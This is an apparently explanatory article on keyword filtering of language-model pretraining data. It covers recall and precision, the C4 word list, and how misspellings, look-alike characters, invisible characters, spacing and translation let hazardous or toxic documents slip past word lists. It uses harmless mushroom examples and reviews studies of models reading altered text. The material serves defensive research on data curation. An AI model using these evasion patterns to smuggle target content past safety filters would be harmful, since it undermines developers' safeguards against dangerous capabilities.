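# Keyword filtering of pretraining data and the altered text that gets past it

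## Why a word list and a language model can read the same page differently

Developers use keyword filtering to keep unwanted text, such as hate speech, abuse, or technical material that would help someone make a weapon, out of a language model's pretraining data. Before training, they check documents against a list of words and phrases and remove or set aside any that contain a listed term. Because the list matches spellings, a document on the same subject can pass the check if its keywords are misspelled or oddly spaced, or if it is in another language, and a language model can often still make sense of it.

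Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. The developer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives the amount as hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, from books, code repositories, web pages and archives. A run takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Nobody marks which parts of the text the model should learn, and it can learn anything that helps with prediction, including grammar, chemistry and the tone of a forum quarrel. In post-training, developers then train the model further on chosen examples and feedback so that it follows instructions and refuses some of them.

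### Why developers filter the data

Post-training needs less computing power than pretraining, but it tends to change how a model responds while leaving much of its dangerous knowledge in place. Anyone who holds the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) can recover that knowledge with a little more training. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of models trained on filtered data, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that attackers could consistently undo existing protections within several hundred steps of further training. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) write that unlearning, which tries to erase particular knowledge from a finished model, may leave some of the harmful content behind or damage other abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude that the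 natural alternative is to shape a model's abilities during pretraining.

The argument is strongest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once such a model is released, its developer cannot monitor its use or recall it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore favour measures taken before the weights exist, reasoning that no user can reactivate a capability the model never learned.

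A user can still teach a filtered model the missing capability from scratch. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins, as intended, but further training on the missing virus families restored the lost performance for about 80 dollars of computing time, even with the largest model. The price may be quite different for a text model. Still, it seems better to think of a filter as increasing how much further training on the removed material a model needs to match an unfiltered one. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt or through a search tool, as Tse and colleagues point out.

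The argument also depends on the filter having worked. "Never learned" applies to the whole training corpus, so target documents that got past the filter may make it partly false.

Most developers filter their pretraining data, though often not for dangerous knowledge. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the usual filters as simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful content, such as pages from particular addresses or explicit profanity. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers removed sexual and similar "not safe for work" material and sensitive personal data, and left detection tailored to individual harms for future training runs. Other developers say they filter for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the frontier developers they looked at gave precise details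 of what they removed or how they judged the result.

### Hazardous and toxic text, keyword and classifier filters

The text a developer wants to remove, called the target content, is either hazardous or toxic. Hazardous text contains dangerous technical knowledge, such as a laboratory method for altering a virus or a way of breaking into a control system. It is often sober in tone and full of specialist terms. Toxic text is abusive or hateful, and may contain no useful information. Neither kind has a clear boundary, since the same laboratory method can serve vaccine research, and a news report may quote a slur to condemn it.

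O'Brien and colleagues suspect that technical knowledge and hostility respond differently to filtering. A model can learn a precise technical fact only from the few documents that contain it, so removing those documents should remove the fact. Hostility doesn't depend on such precise knowledge. They offer this as a hypothesis to explain why filtering out biological knowledge gave durable protection in their own work, while filtering out toxic text had given other researchers mixed results. If they are right, there is little reason to assume that a finding about insults also applies to virology, or vice versa.

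A keyword filter, or blocklist, flags any document that contains a listed term. Some variants require two or more terms, and others measure how densely the terms occur. Chen and colleagues built a density-based filter from the names of things connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it needed the least computation of the methods they tried. A classifier filter is a model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. It scores each new document, and developers remove those that score above a threshold they choose. Lowering the threshold removes more of the target content but also more harmless text.

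Classifiers cost more to run than keyword filters, and the difference adds up over hundreds of millions of documents. Chen and colleagues got their best test scores from a large language model given written instructions, but it was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller model. Another way to save money is a cascade, in which a keyword filter checks every document and a classifier checks only the ones the filter flags. The classifier then never receives a document that contains no listed term in a form the filter can match.

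### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a filter works. Recall is the share of target content that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged content that is target content. In an invented collection of 1,000 documents, 50 are target content and a keyword filter flags 100.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target content | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other text | 60 | 890 | 950 |
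| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The ten target documents that passed are the filter's false negatives, also called leakage because they stay in the training data. Precision is 40 out of 100, or 40%, so the developer loses 60 harmless documents to remove 40 harmful ones. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a filter that flagged nothing would sort 950 of the 1,000 documents correctly, 20 more than this one.

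Suppose that ten of the 40 flagged target documents had spelled the listed terms differently. The filter would miss them too. Recall would fall to 30 out of 50, or 60%, and precision to 30 out of 90, or 33%, even though the filter and the subject of the documents were the same. Altered text is text like this, which keeps its meaning but no longer matches a listed term. Someone may have altered it on purpose, but scanning errors and translators can also produce it.

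The example assumes that a twentieth of the documents are hazardous, but the share in a web corpus is probably far lower. If only five documents in 1,000 were target content and the filter kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, it would catch four of them and flag about 63 harmless ones. Recall would still be 80%, but precision would drop to about 6%. Putting a classifier behind the word list is attractive because it can clear many of the 63 harmless documents, but it can't catch the target document that the word list missed.

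*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists and policymakers from 13 countries, calls for data curation with high precision and high recall, at low cost and across the many languages of the internet. How high recall must be is unsettled. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. They might, because a larger model could learn more from the same ten documents that get past the filter.

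### What happens to a misspelled word

A keyword filter compares characters, but a language model usually receives text that a program called a tokeniser has converted into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, builds this vocabulary starting from single symbols. It repeatedly finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a sample of text and merges the pair into a new symbol, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as single tokens and rare ones as several. Each token has a number that points to a list of values, called an embedding, which the model uses in its calculations.

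The word "doctor" may well be one token, while the typo "doctro" breaks into two or three, though the exact split depends on the tokeniser. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *TokSuite* that a tokeniser built from web text is more likely to have a single token for "teh", because people type it so often. Correctly spelled words can split too, as when "Ostriches" becomes four pieces in an example from *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025).

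A filter that searches for the exact string "doctor" misses "doctro" because the two strings don't match. A language model receives the fragments of the misspelled word along with the surrounding text. In "the doctro wrote her a prescription", the other words leave little doubt that "doctro" means "doctor", and pretraining trains the model to use context in this way.

Models also routinely have to connect different token sequences with one word. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, list 16 forms of "strawberry" that differ only in capital letters, a leading space or an adjoining punctuation mark. GPT-4's tokeniser uses 22 distinct tokens to represent them. A keyword filter that ignores capitals and looks for the word anywhere in a string would match all 16, whereas a model has to learn from data that they belong together. The same filter would miss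 the misspelling "strawbery", but for the model it is just another variant to connect with the word.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, looked for this process inside three models. They split ordinary test questions into single characters and checked, layer by layer, whether they could read the original whole-word tokens from the models' internal states. At the best layer, they recovered between 51% and 97% of the tokens, depending on the model and the test. When they removed the rebuilt words from the early layers onwards, accuracy fell substantially, which suggests that the models were relying on them. The loss of accuracy from splitting the text varied widely between models. On a set of easy science questions, Gemma-2-9B lost 3.5 percentage points and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B lost 35.8. Unlike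 misspelled text, the split questions also kept every letter correct and in the right order.

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each that differed only in their tokenisers, and gave them simple questions in clean and altered versions. Noise such as typing errors, scanning errors and stray spaces lowered accuracy by an average of 15% in English and 21% in the other four languages, relative to the clean versions. Decorative Unicode lettering, which looks like ordinary text to a person but uses different character codes, lowered it by 53%. The one model that largely avoided this drop had a tokeniser that first converts such characters to their standard form. So an alteration that defeats a word list may also defeat the model, or at least make it less accurate, and the effect depends heavily on the kind of alteration. These experiments all tested finished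 models on altered questions. Learning a new fact from altered text during pretraining is a different task, and a model that can do one may not be able to do the other.

### What there is to find out

Keyword filtering raises three separate questions: how much target content gets past the filter, whether the model learns from it, and how anyone would know. Poor recall may do little harm if the missed text is too garbled to teach the model anything or if there is very little of it, but even a filter with excellent recall may fail if the few documents it misses are clear and complete.

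A developer can estimate a filter's precision directly by reading the documents it flagged. The documents it missed are unmarked and mixed in with everything else that passed, so estimating recall requires a separate sample of target content. If someone collected that sample with the same word list, it will leave out the same documents the filter missed. The alternative is to train the model and test it for knowledge of the target content.

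The usual test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, built it from several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, written by academics and technical consultants. Because publishing dangerous questions would have defeated the purpose, the questions cover knowledge that precedes, is close to or is a component of the dangerous knowledge, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled information. They think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine the pieces into a weapon.

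Each question has four possible answers, so blind guessing earns about 25%. Chen and colleagues therefore count only the part of a score above 25% when they calculate how much knowledge a filter removed. Not all of that part reflects knowledge, because the wording of the answers sometimes reveals the correct one.

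## How keyword matching works and how altered text escapes it

A keyword filter extracts plain text from a web page, standardizes it, compares it with a list of terms, and removes the page if there are enough matches. Altered text can get past the filter at any of these steps. As a harmless example, a developer who wants to remove pages about wild mushrooms might list "morel", "chanterelle", "bolete", "mycelium" and "spore".

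### From web page to decision

A web page arrives as HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page, and a program called an extractor pulls out the readable text. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors on the same pages, then cleaned and filtered each set of results in the same way. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. The extractors handled tables especially badly: jusText generally left them out, resiliparse sometimes merged neighbouring columns, and trafilatura sometimes lost the contents of cells. If a page has its listed terms in a table, the extractor may delete them before the filter runs. Those terms won't reach the model either, but the paragraphs around the table still may, and they could explain where the mushrooms grow and how to pick them.

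Normalisation converts the extracted text to a standard form, typically with lower-case letters, single spaces and one code for each character, so that "Morel" and "MOREL" both match "morel". Every such conversion also merges some strings that meant different things, such as "Polish" and "polish" when both are put in lower case.

The filter then searches for the listed terms, usually by combining them into a regular expression, a compact description of the strings to look for. A search for "morel" anywhere in the text also finds morello cherries and the Mexican city of Morelia. Matching only whole words excludes both, but it also misses "morels" unless the plural is on the list. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so whole-word matching needs another program to guess where words begin and end. Wrong guesses can cause serious errors, because a character that forms part of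 an offensive word may also appear in several mild ones.

The last step is to apply a rule that decides which documents to remove. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch language model whose developers removed every document with even one listed term. They knowingly listed ambiguous words such as "zak", which is also the ordinary word for a bag. They were continuing the training of an existing model and wanted only high-quality text. Requiring two or more terms would keep a restaurant review that mentions a morel once, but also a short foraging tip that contains only one listed word. A density rule divides the number of listed terms by the number of words, so a long cookbook with three mushroom recipes can pass while a short foraging guide is removed. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak et al., 2024) lists a ratio of this kind among the filters for ROOTS, a multilingual corpus.

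Developers also choose how much to remove at a time. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested two word lists by flagging single sentences. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) blocked a whole website if more than 0.5% of its pages contained listed expressions. The developers set this threshold by hand to favour recall, and accepted that they would block many harmless sites. Such a rule can remove a page with no recognisable keyword if enough other pages on the site have one.

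### The C4 list

The best-known word list in pretraining is the one used to filter the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, built C4 from the April 2019 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among other cleaning steps, they removed every page that contained any word on a public list of obscene terms. The list was originally made for a different purpose. In *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, its maintainers say they choose words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and admit that the answer is subjective.

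Hugging Face has published a copy of the code that built C4. The code matched terms so literally that it could miss them even in text nobody had altered to evade the filter. It went through each page line by line and removed the page if it found a listed term with a non-letter immediately before and after it. If "morel" had been on the list, the code would have removed a page containing "We found a morel." or "a morel-hunting trip", but not one containing only "We found morels." It would usually have missed the word in a heading too, because it discarded lines without closing punctuation before it looked for listed terms, and headings rarely end in a full stop. It would also have missed the word at the start of a line, as in "Morel season starts in April", because the pattern needed a character in front of the term.

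Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, released a version of C4 made without the word list. According to Hugging Face, the filtered version has 364.9 million training documents and takes up 305 gigabytes, and the version without the list has 393.4 million and takes up 380. The list therefore removed about 7% of the documents but 20% of the data, so the average removed page was about three times as long as the average page that stayed. A rule that needs only one match tends to remove longer pages because each extra paragraph is another chance to contain a listed word.

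### The Alignment Pretraining list

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a more complicated rule in a more recent paper, *Alignment Pretraining*. They wanted to know whether models behave worse because they are trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. To get a corpus with almost no discussion of AI, they wrote a list of 685 terms by hand. Any one of 221 terms was enough to remove a document, including the names of fictional AIs and real laboratories and general terms such as "LLM" and "transformer". The other 464 terms counted only in pairs, so a document had to contain both one of 128 words for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and one of 336 other words, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals". The filter ignored case and searched the whole document, so the two words could be pages apart. It would remove a school's report on its robot competition and its goals for the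 year, or an article about an electrical transformer.

To tune the list, Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents, of which 230 were target content. They aimed to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for a shorter stage that followed. On one set of test questions, a model trained on the filtered data chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on unfiltered data.

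The list's recall on new documents is harder to estimate because Tice and colleagues used the same 230 documents to design the list and to judge it. They had also found many of the labelled documents by searching for science-fiction terms or drawing on collections of AI safety writing, where the usual vocabulary is common. A story about a malevolent machine that uses none of these words would probably get past the list and be absent from the test documents. They deliberately put recall ahead of precision because their question was scientific, and they consider the list unsuitable for training a production model.

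### Misspellings and scanning errors

Spelling mistakes are the best-measured alteration, though the main measurements are old. In *Orthographic Errors in Web Pages*, Ringlstetter, Schulz and Mihov (2006) applied common kinds of error to dictionaries of correct words and counted how often the resulting misspellings occurred in web pages. They found 2.5 and 2.2 errors per 1,000 words in two general English collections totalling about 1,750 pages. Nearly all of these could be typing errors. Scanning errors came to only 0.06 or 0.07 per 1,000 words, although a corpus with many scanned books would have far more.

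The errors were unevenly spread. The cleanest 80% of pages averaged about 0.7 errors per 1,000 words, while the worst group, pages with ten or more per 1,000, averaged over 20. The rate also varied by subject. English pages from a search on neurology had 2.1 errors per 1,000 words, those on mushrooms 4.1 and those on fish 7.1. Ringlstetter and colleagues suggest that pages on hobbies have more errors than pages on scientific subjects. If so, a filter for technical material may miss fewer documents because of typos than a filter for forum abuse. Error rates in other kinds of writing cover a similar range. A summary posted to Corpora-List, a mailing list for linguists, gives 0.5 errors per 1,000 words for Associated Press news copy and 25 for handwritten essays by secondary-school pupils.

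The usual fix is approximate matching, which matches any string within a certain edit distance of a listed term. Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. Approximate matching works well for "chanterelle", because the misspelling "chantrelle" is one edit away and hardly any other English word is. But "morel" is one edit away from "moral", "model", "motel" and "more", and "spore" is one edit away from "store", "score" and "sport". A filter that allowed one error in these short words would remove a large part of the web. Long technical terms are usually safer, but "ethane" and "ethene" differ by one letter and are different chemicals.

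Another option is to add likely misspellings to the list. The error dictionaries that Ringlstetter and colleagues built give a rough guide to how well this would work. In the cleanest English pages, the dictionaries covered about half of the real errors, and 72% of their matches were real errors. In the worst pages, they covered 67% of the errors, and 95% of their matches were real. False alarms are a bigger problem in clean text because it has fewer real errors to find. In the cleanest German pages, a fifth of all matches were names of people and places.

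Running a spelling corrector over the whole corpus before filtering doesn't fully solve the problem of altered text. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) explains that people disagree on what counts as a misspelling, and that some words have two standard forms, such as "labor" and "labour". A corrector can also erase a keyword before the filter can match it, for example by changing "bolete" to "delete" if "bolete" isn't in its vocabulary.

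### Substituted characters

Most readers can tell that "m0rel" means "morel". Sperduti and Moreo note that some writers misspell words on purpose to get past spam filters and content moderation, for example by using look-alike characters in spam. Writers also substitute characters without trying to evade a filter. German writers who can't easily type "ä" may write "ae", and the Swiss always write "ss" for "ß". Ringlstetter and colleagues found 0.6 to 1.4 cases of the "ae" kind and 0.8 to 1.0 of the "ss" kind per 1,000 words in general German pages, and almost none in English pages. There seems to be no published rate for deliberate look-alikes in a pretraining corpus.

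Normalisation undoes some of these alterations. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, defines a conversion that turns decorative, full-width and joined letters into ordinary ones. It doesn't change a Cyrillic "о", which is a different letter from the Latin "o" it resembles, so a filter also needs a table of look-alikes. Applied to Russian text, that table turns the word for litter, "сор", into "cop". Replacing "ß" with "ss" makes the German words for measurements ("Maße") and mass ("Masse") identical. Because the digit "1" can stand for "l" or "i", the filter has to try both, and product codes start to look like words. Applying the look-alike table only to words that mix alphabets would avoid many of these false alarms.

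### Spacing and markup

A hyphen, line break or invisible formatting character inside a word prevents an exact match. Most of these come from page layout, not from the writer. PDF files split words at the ends of lines, web pages contain "soft" hyphens that a browser shows only where a word breaks across lines, and a merged table column can fuse two words into one. Conversion to plain text damaged a number of PDF documents, especially German ones, so badly that Ringlstetter and colleagues had to leave them out. C4's line-by-line search would also have missed any two-word term with a line break between the words.

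Deleting invisible characters and rejoining words split by line breaks cause few false alarms. Deleting all spaces would catch "m o r e l", but it would also flag "more likely", which becomes "morelikely" and so contains "morel". A more careful rule joins only runs of single letters, and its false alarms are mostly initials and abbreviations.

### Translation and mixed languages

Translation changes almost all of the vocabulary. A French foraging guide has "morille" and "girolle" where an English one has "morel" and "chanterelle", and normalisation can't convert one into the other. C4 largely avoided the problem because Raffel and colleagues also discarded any page that a language detector rated as less than 99% likely to be English. The developer of a multilingual corpus can't do that and needs a list for every language. The maintainers of the obscenity list offer 28 lists, including two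 for French, but a specialist list would need translators who know the subject. Combining the lists also causes new false alarms. The German word for poison is "Gift", so a filter that looked for it in every language would remove English pages about presents.

Technical text is a partial exception, because some of its vocabulary stays the same across languages. The scientific name "Morchella" appears in both French and English guides. In *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found English terms such as "CAR-T", a cancer treatment, inside Chinese sentences. An English keyword list might therefore catch some Chinese technical documents, but not reliably.

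The share of documents that mix languages depends on the corpus. Wang and colleagues found Chinese-English mixing in about 51% of the documents in a Chinese educational web corpus, but in only 0.4% of those in a comparable English one. An English keyword list still matches a term when the writer adds a translation in brackets, as in "morels (羊肚菌)", but misses it when the writer uses only the Chinese word. Bracketed translations of single terms were the most common kind of mixing in the English corpus, while in the Chinese corpus English terms more often stood alone.

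Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a sample of 240 billion tokens for documents that mix English with German, French or Spanish. They used a language detector to find candidates and a large language model to check them. About 2% of the corpus was bilingual. Of these documents, 14% contained the same text in both languages, such as thesis abstracts, and an English list still works on those. Another 14% were accidental mixtures, such as an English article with a French notice about browser software. The remaining 72% contained code-switching and often came from social media, forums and shopping sites. That is about 1.4% of the corpus, and only some of those documents would have a listed term in the language that the filter doesn't cover. Documents written entirely in another language are probably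 a much larger gap when a developer runs an English list over a multilingual corpus.

### Synonyms, slang and new terms

A page can describe "the honeycombed mushroom that comes up in early spring" without using a listed word, even if the writer isn't trying to disguise anything. Slang and terms that come into use after the developer finishes the list also get past the filter. Such pages are probably common, but a search for listed words can't count them.

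Normalisation helps only with different forms of the same word. Stemming cuts off endings so that "spores" matches "spore", but a widely used English stemmer also reduces "university" and "universe" to the same string. To catch other words, the developer has to add terms, and broader terms have more innocent uses. Adding "mushroom" to the list would also match mushroom clouds and mushrooming costs. More seriously, a filter may remove a medical article on suicide prevention because it contains the word "self-harm", as Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. Requiring a second term helps when the innocent uses appear alongside different words, but the prevention article is likely to contain most of the same words as a harmful page.

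### How many terms have to change

Whether a document escapes depends on how many listed terms it contains and how many of them change. Suppose that it contains k terms, that each one changes independently with probability q, and that the filter flags a document if at least two terms survive. The document escapes if none survives or exactly one does. The chance that all k terms change is q^k. For exactly one survivor, there are k ways to pick it, a chance of 1 − q that it stays intact, and a chance of q^(k−1) that all the others change. The probability of escape is therefore

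q^k + k(1 − q)q^(k−1).

| Listed terms (k) | q = 0.3% | q = 3% | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 5.9% | 19% | 75% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 0.003% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 50% | 99.3% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.05% | 19% | 97.7% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 1.1% | 91.4% |

The table is an illustration, not an estimate for any real filter, but its columns correspond loosely to real conditions. Ringlstetter and colleagues thought the true number of errors was about 1.4 times what their dictionaries found, which gives an error rate of roughly 0.3% for ordinary English pages and 3% for the worst. The rate may be higher for specialist terms, because it was calculated by dividing errors in words of five or more letters by all the words on the page. Even so, random typos would almost never hide a document with five listed terms. They could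 hide a short document with only two, since a single error is enough. The last column is closer to translation, where even ten terms give little protection.

Other decision rules change these numbers. If one surviving term is enough to flag a document, the probability of escape is q^k, so a document with two terms and a 10% chance of alteration escapes 1% of the time instead of 19%, but this rule also raises more false alarms. With a density rule, extra length doesn't make a page easier to catch. A page with 20 listed terms in 1,000 words has twice the density that a 1% threshold requires, and it escapes once more than half of its terms have changed, as would a page ten times as long with the same density. A rule that needs one word from each of two groups, like the one that Tice and colleagues used, depends on the rarer group. If a page mentions robots ten times but has only one of the negative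 words, a typo in that word can be enough for the page to escape.

The weakest part of the model is its assumption that terms change independently. Someone who believes the word is "chantrelle" will spell it that way every time, and a scanner that misreads a letter in one place is likely to misread it elsewhere. If all the terms in a document change together or not at all, the probability of escape is q, however many terms there are. With five terms and q at 10%, the probability is 10%, compared with 0.05% if the terms change independently.

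The number of documents that escape also depends on how the alterations are distributed among them. Suppose every document contains five listed terms, and 5% of all terms are altered on average. If the alterations are spread evenly, 0.003% of documents escape. If nine in ten documents have no altered terms and the rest have half of theirs altered on average, the overall rate is still 5%, but 1.9% of documents escape, more than 600 times as many. Web pages look more like the second case, since most have few errors and a small number have many. Estimates based on a corpus's average error rate can therefore be much too low.

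## Whether models can read altered text and learn from it

A document that gets past a keyword filter does harm only if the model learns something from it. Most research on altered text tests only whether a trained model can answer altered questions, whose words it has already learned from clean text. To learn from an altered document in pretraining, a model has to store a new fact in its weights and produce it later when someone asks in ordinary spelling.

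A model that reads altered text well won't necessarily learn from it. A model that reads a strange format poorly at first may still learn from it, since it may get better at reading the format if the training data contain enough of it.

### Reading scrambled and noisy text

The best-known early test is *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected 346 multiple-choice questions about recent news, each with a passage that contained the answer, and scrambled all the letters in every word of the passage. They scored each model on a scale from 0%, its accuracy when random letters replaced the words, to 100%, its accuracy with the clean passage. GPT-4 scored 87.8%. When asked to restore the original sentences, it removed about 95% of the edit distance between the scrambled and clean versions.

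Other models of the time came close to GPT-4 only when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place. On a set of algebra problems, scrambling the letters in every word of the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 67% to 64%, but GPT-3.5-turbo's from 53% to 30%. Cao and colleagues couldn't say why GPT-4 did so well. They suggested that its training data might contain many errors, that its developers might have trained it to remove noise, or that the ability comes with model size.

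Altered text breaks words into unfamiliar tokens, and it may also add meaningless characters. Scrambling combines these two difficulties, but more recent tests separate them. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted an invisible formatting character after every character of a question to discourage cheating in online exams. A student sees nothing unusual, but a model that receives the copied text gets "the" as six tokens, three of which are noise. For comparison, they split clean questions into single characters without adding anything. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

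| Model | Clean text | Split into characters | One noise character after each | Three noise characters after each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | not tested | 88.5% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | not tested | 82.2% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, without extended reasoning | 94.1% | 91.4% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% | 10.0% | 1.1% |

Splitting the text lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score by about 5 percentage points, while adding a noise character after each letter lowered it by 84. Broken-up words are evidently not the main obstacle for a large model, which fits evidence from Yang and colleagues that models rebuild whole words from single characters in their early layers. Very small models do struggle with splitting alone. Qwen3-0.6B's score, for example, fell from 59% to 24%.

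Regular noise was much easier to ignore than varied noise. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when Zhuo and colleagues used the same invisible character every time, but 2.2% when they drew from all 256 available characters. However, adding the same visible letter, a capital "A", after every character lowered accuracy to 3.2%, because the tokeniser often merged the "A" with its neighbours into tokens unrelated to the original word. Noisy text was also harder to read when it was longer. With one noise character after each letter, putting irrelevant background text in front of the problem reduced accuracy from 43.4% to as little as 5.2%, though the same background did no harm in clean text. Pretraining documents are often much longer than a maths problem, so a model may fail to follow a heavily altered document.

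These scores also depend on the model cleaning up the text before it answers. In about two thirds of its answers to the noisy problems, Qwen3-30B first wrote out a clean version of the question, not always correctly, and then solved that. Showing it one example of this procedure raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. During pretraining, a model predicts each token directly from the text before it and can't write a clean copy first, so prompt tests may overstate how much of the same text it would understand in training. Some of the cleaning does seem to happen during reading, though. Qwen3-30B rewrote the text a word at a time instead of skipping every second character, and in a related model, Qwen3-14B, Zhuo and colleagues found components that attended mostly to the real characters. They offer this as an unconfirmed hypothesis about the mechanism.

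### Alterations that still cause errors

Tests from 2026 show that typing errors still lower the accuracy of newer models. Korean writing groups letters, called jamo, into blocks that each represent a syllable, so an error in one letter changes the whole block. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such errors in exam questions lowered accuracy more than deleting spaces did, both in smaller models and in two large ones, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. Most other typo studies concentrate on English, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out, so their results may underestimate the effect of typos in other writing systems.

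Altering more of a text doesn't always make it harder for a model to read. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) describes a test in which models had to find missing or added lines in contracts, code changes and mathematical reasoning as stray spaces broke up more and more of the words. Performance did not decline steadily across the eleven levels, which ran from clean text to fully separated letters. A document's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can read it, as it is to whether the document escapes a filter.

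Models also tend to recover the general meaning of altered text more easily than its exact form. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested them on 3,543 scrambled Chinese, Japanese and Korean expressions, each with a single conventional order. The models frequently explained an expression correctly but failed to restore its order. The general meaning may be all that matters for toxic text, but technical text often depends on an exact name or quantity that context can't always supply. A reader can repair "bake the bred for 45 minutes", but not a recipe that says 54 minutes when it should say 45. Cao and colleagues left the numerals in their passages intact, so GPT-4's high scores don't measure how well it handles errors of this kind.

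### Other languages in English training data

The longest-standing evidence on learning, as opposed to reading, comes from language filters. Developers of English models used to discard foreign text, yet their models still had some ability in other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language detector over each line of six supposedly English corpora, including a sample of C4. They estimated that the corpora each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of non-English text. This text made up only 0.22% of the training data for the model T5 and 0.78% for RoBERTa. They read 200 of the detected lines from each corpus and found that most were entirely in another language, although the detector had also picked up some dialect English and strings of symbols.

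C4's developers had removed pages that a detector didn't rate as English, so the non-English text that remained is leakage, like text that gets past a keyword filter. The models seem to have learned from it. T5, presented by its developers as an English model, labelled parts of speech in German and Portuguese more accurately than a multilingual version of BERT. Models tended to do better in languages with more leaked text. For the two sizes of RoBERTa, the rank correlation between the amount of leaked text and part-of-speech accuracy was 0.59 and 0.67, where 1 would mean that both measures put the languages in the same order.

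The correlation was weaker for BERT, at 0.31 to 0.34, and only 0.13 for T5. Blevins and Zettlemoyer put this down largely to the tokenisers, which replaced many characters from non-Latin scripts with a placeholder for "unknown", so the models could not read some of the leaked text. When they controlled for non-Latin scripts, T5's correlation rose to 0.31. Whether a model can learn from altered text depends on its tokeniser in the same way. RoBERTa's vocabulary could represent any input, and a model of that kind is more likely to learn from text in unusual characters.

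These findings are all correlations. Languages with a lot of leaked text may also share more words, names and loanwords with English, and a model could use these without having learned from the leaked text. Blevins and Zettlemoyer checked similarity of grammar, which generally predicted ability less well than the amount of text did, but languages can also be similar in other ways. They note that the obvious next step would be to retrain the models on verified English text, but doubt that anyone could clean a web corpus thoroughly enough.

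GPT-2 is an earlier, less formal example. Rathi and Radford recount that its developers trained it in 2019 on English documents that occasionally contained a short run of French, such as a quoted sentence. With suitable prompts, the developers could still get basic French out of it. Rathi and Radford conclude that models can learn from short stretches inside documents mainly about something else, which is part of their case for filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. A density rule would pass such a document too. But the GPT-2 observation had no comparison model trained without the French.

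### Removing and adding mixed-language text

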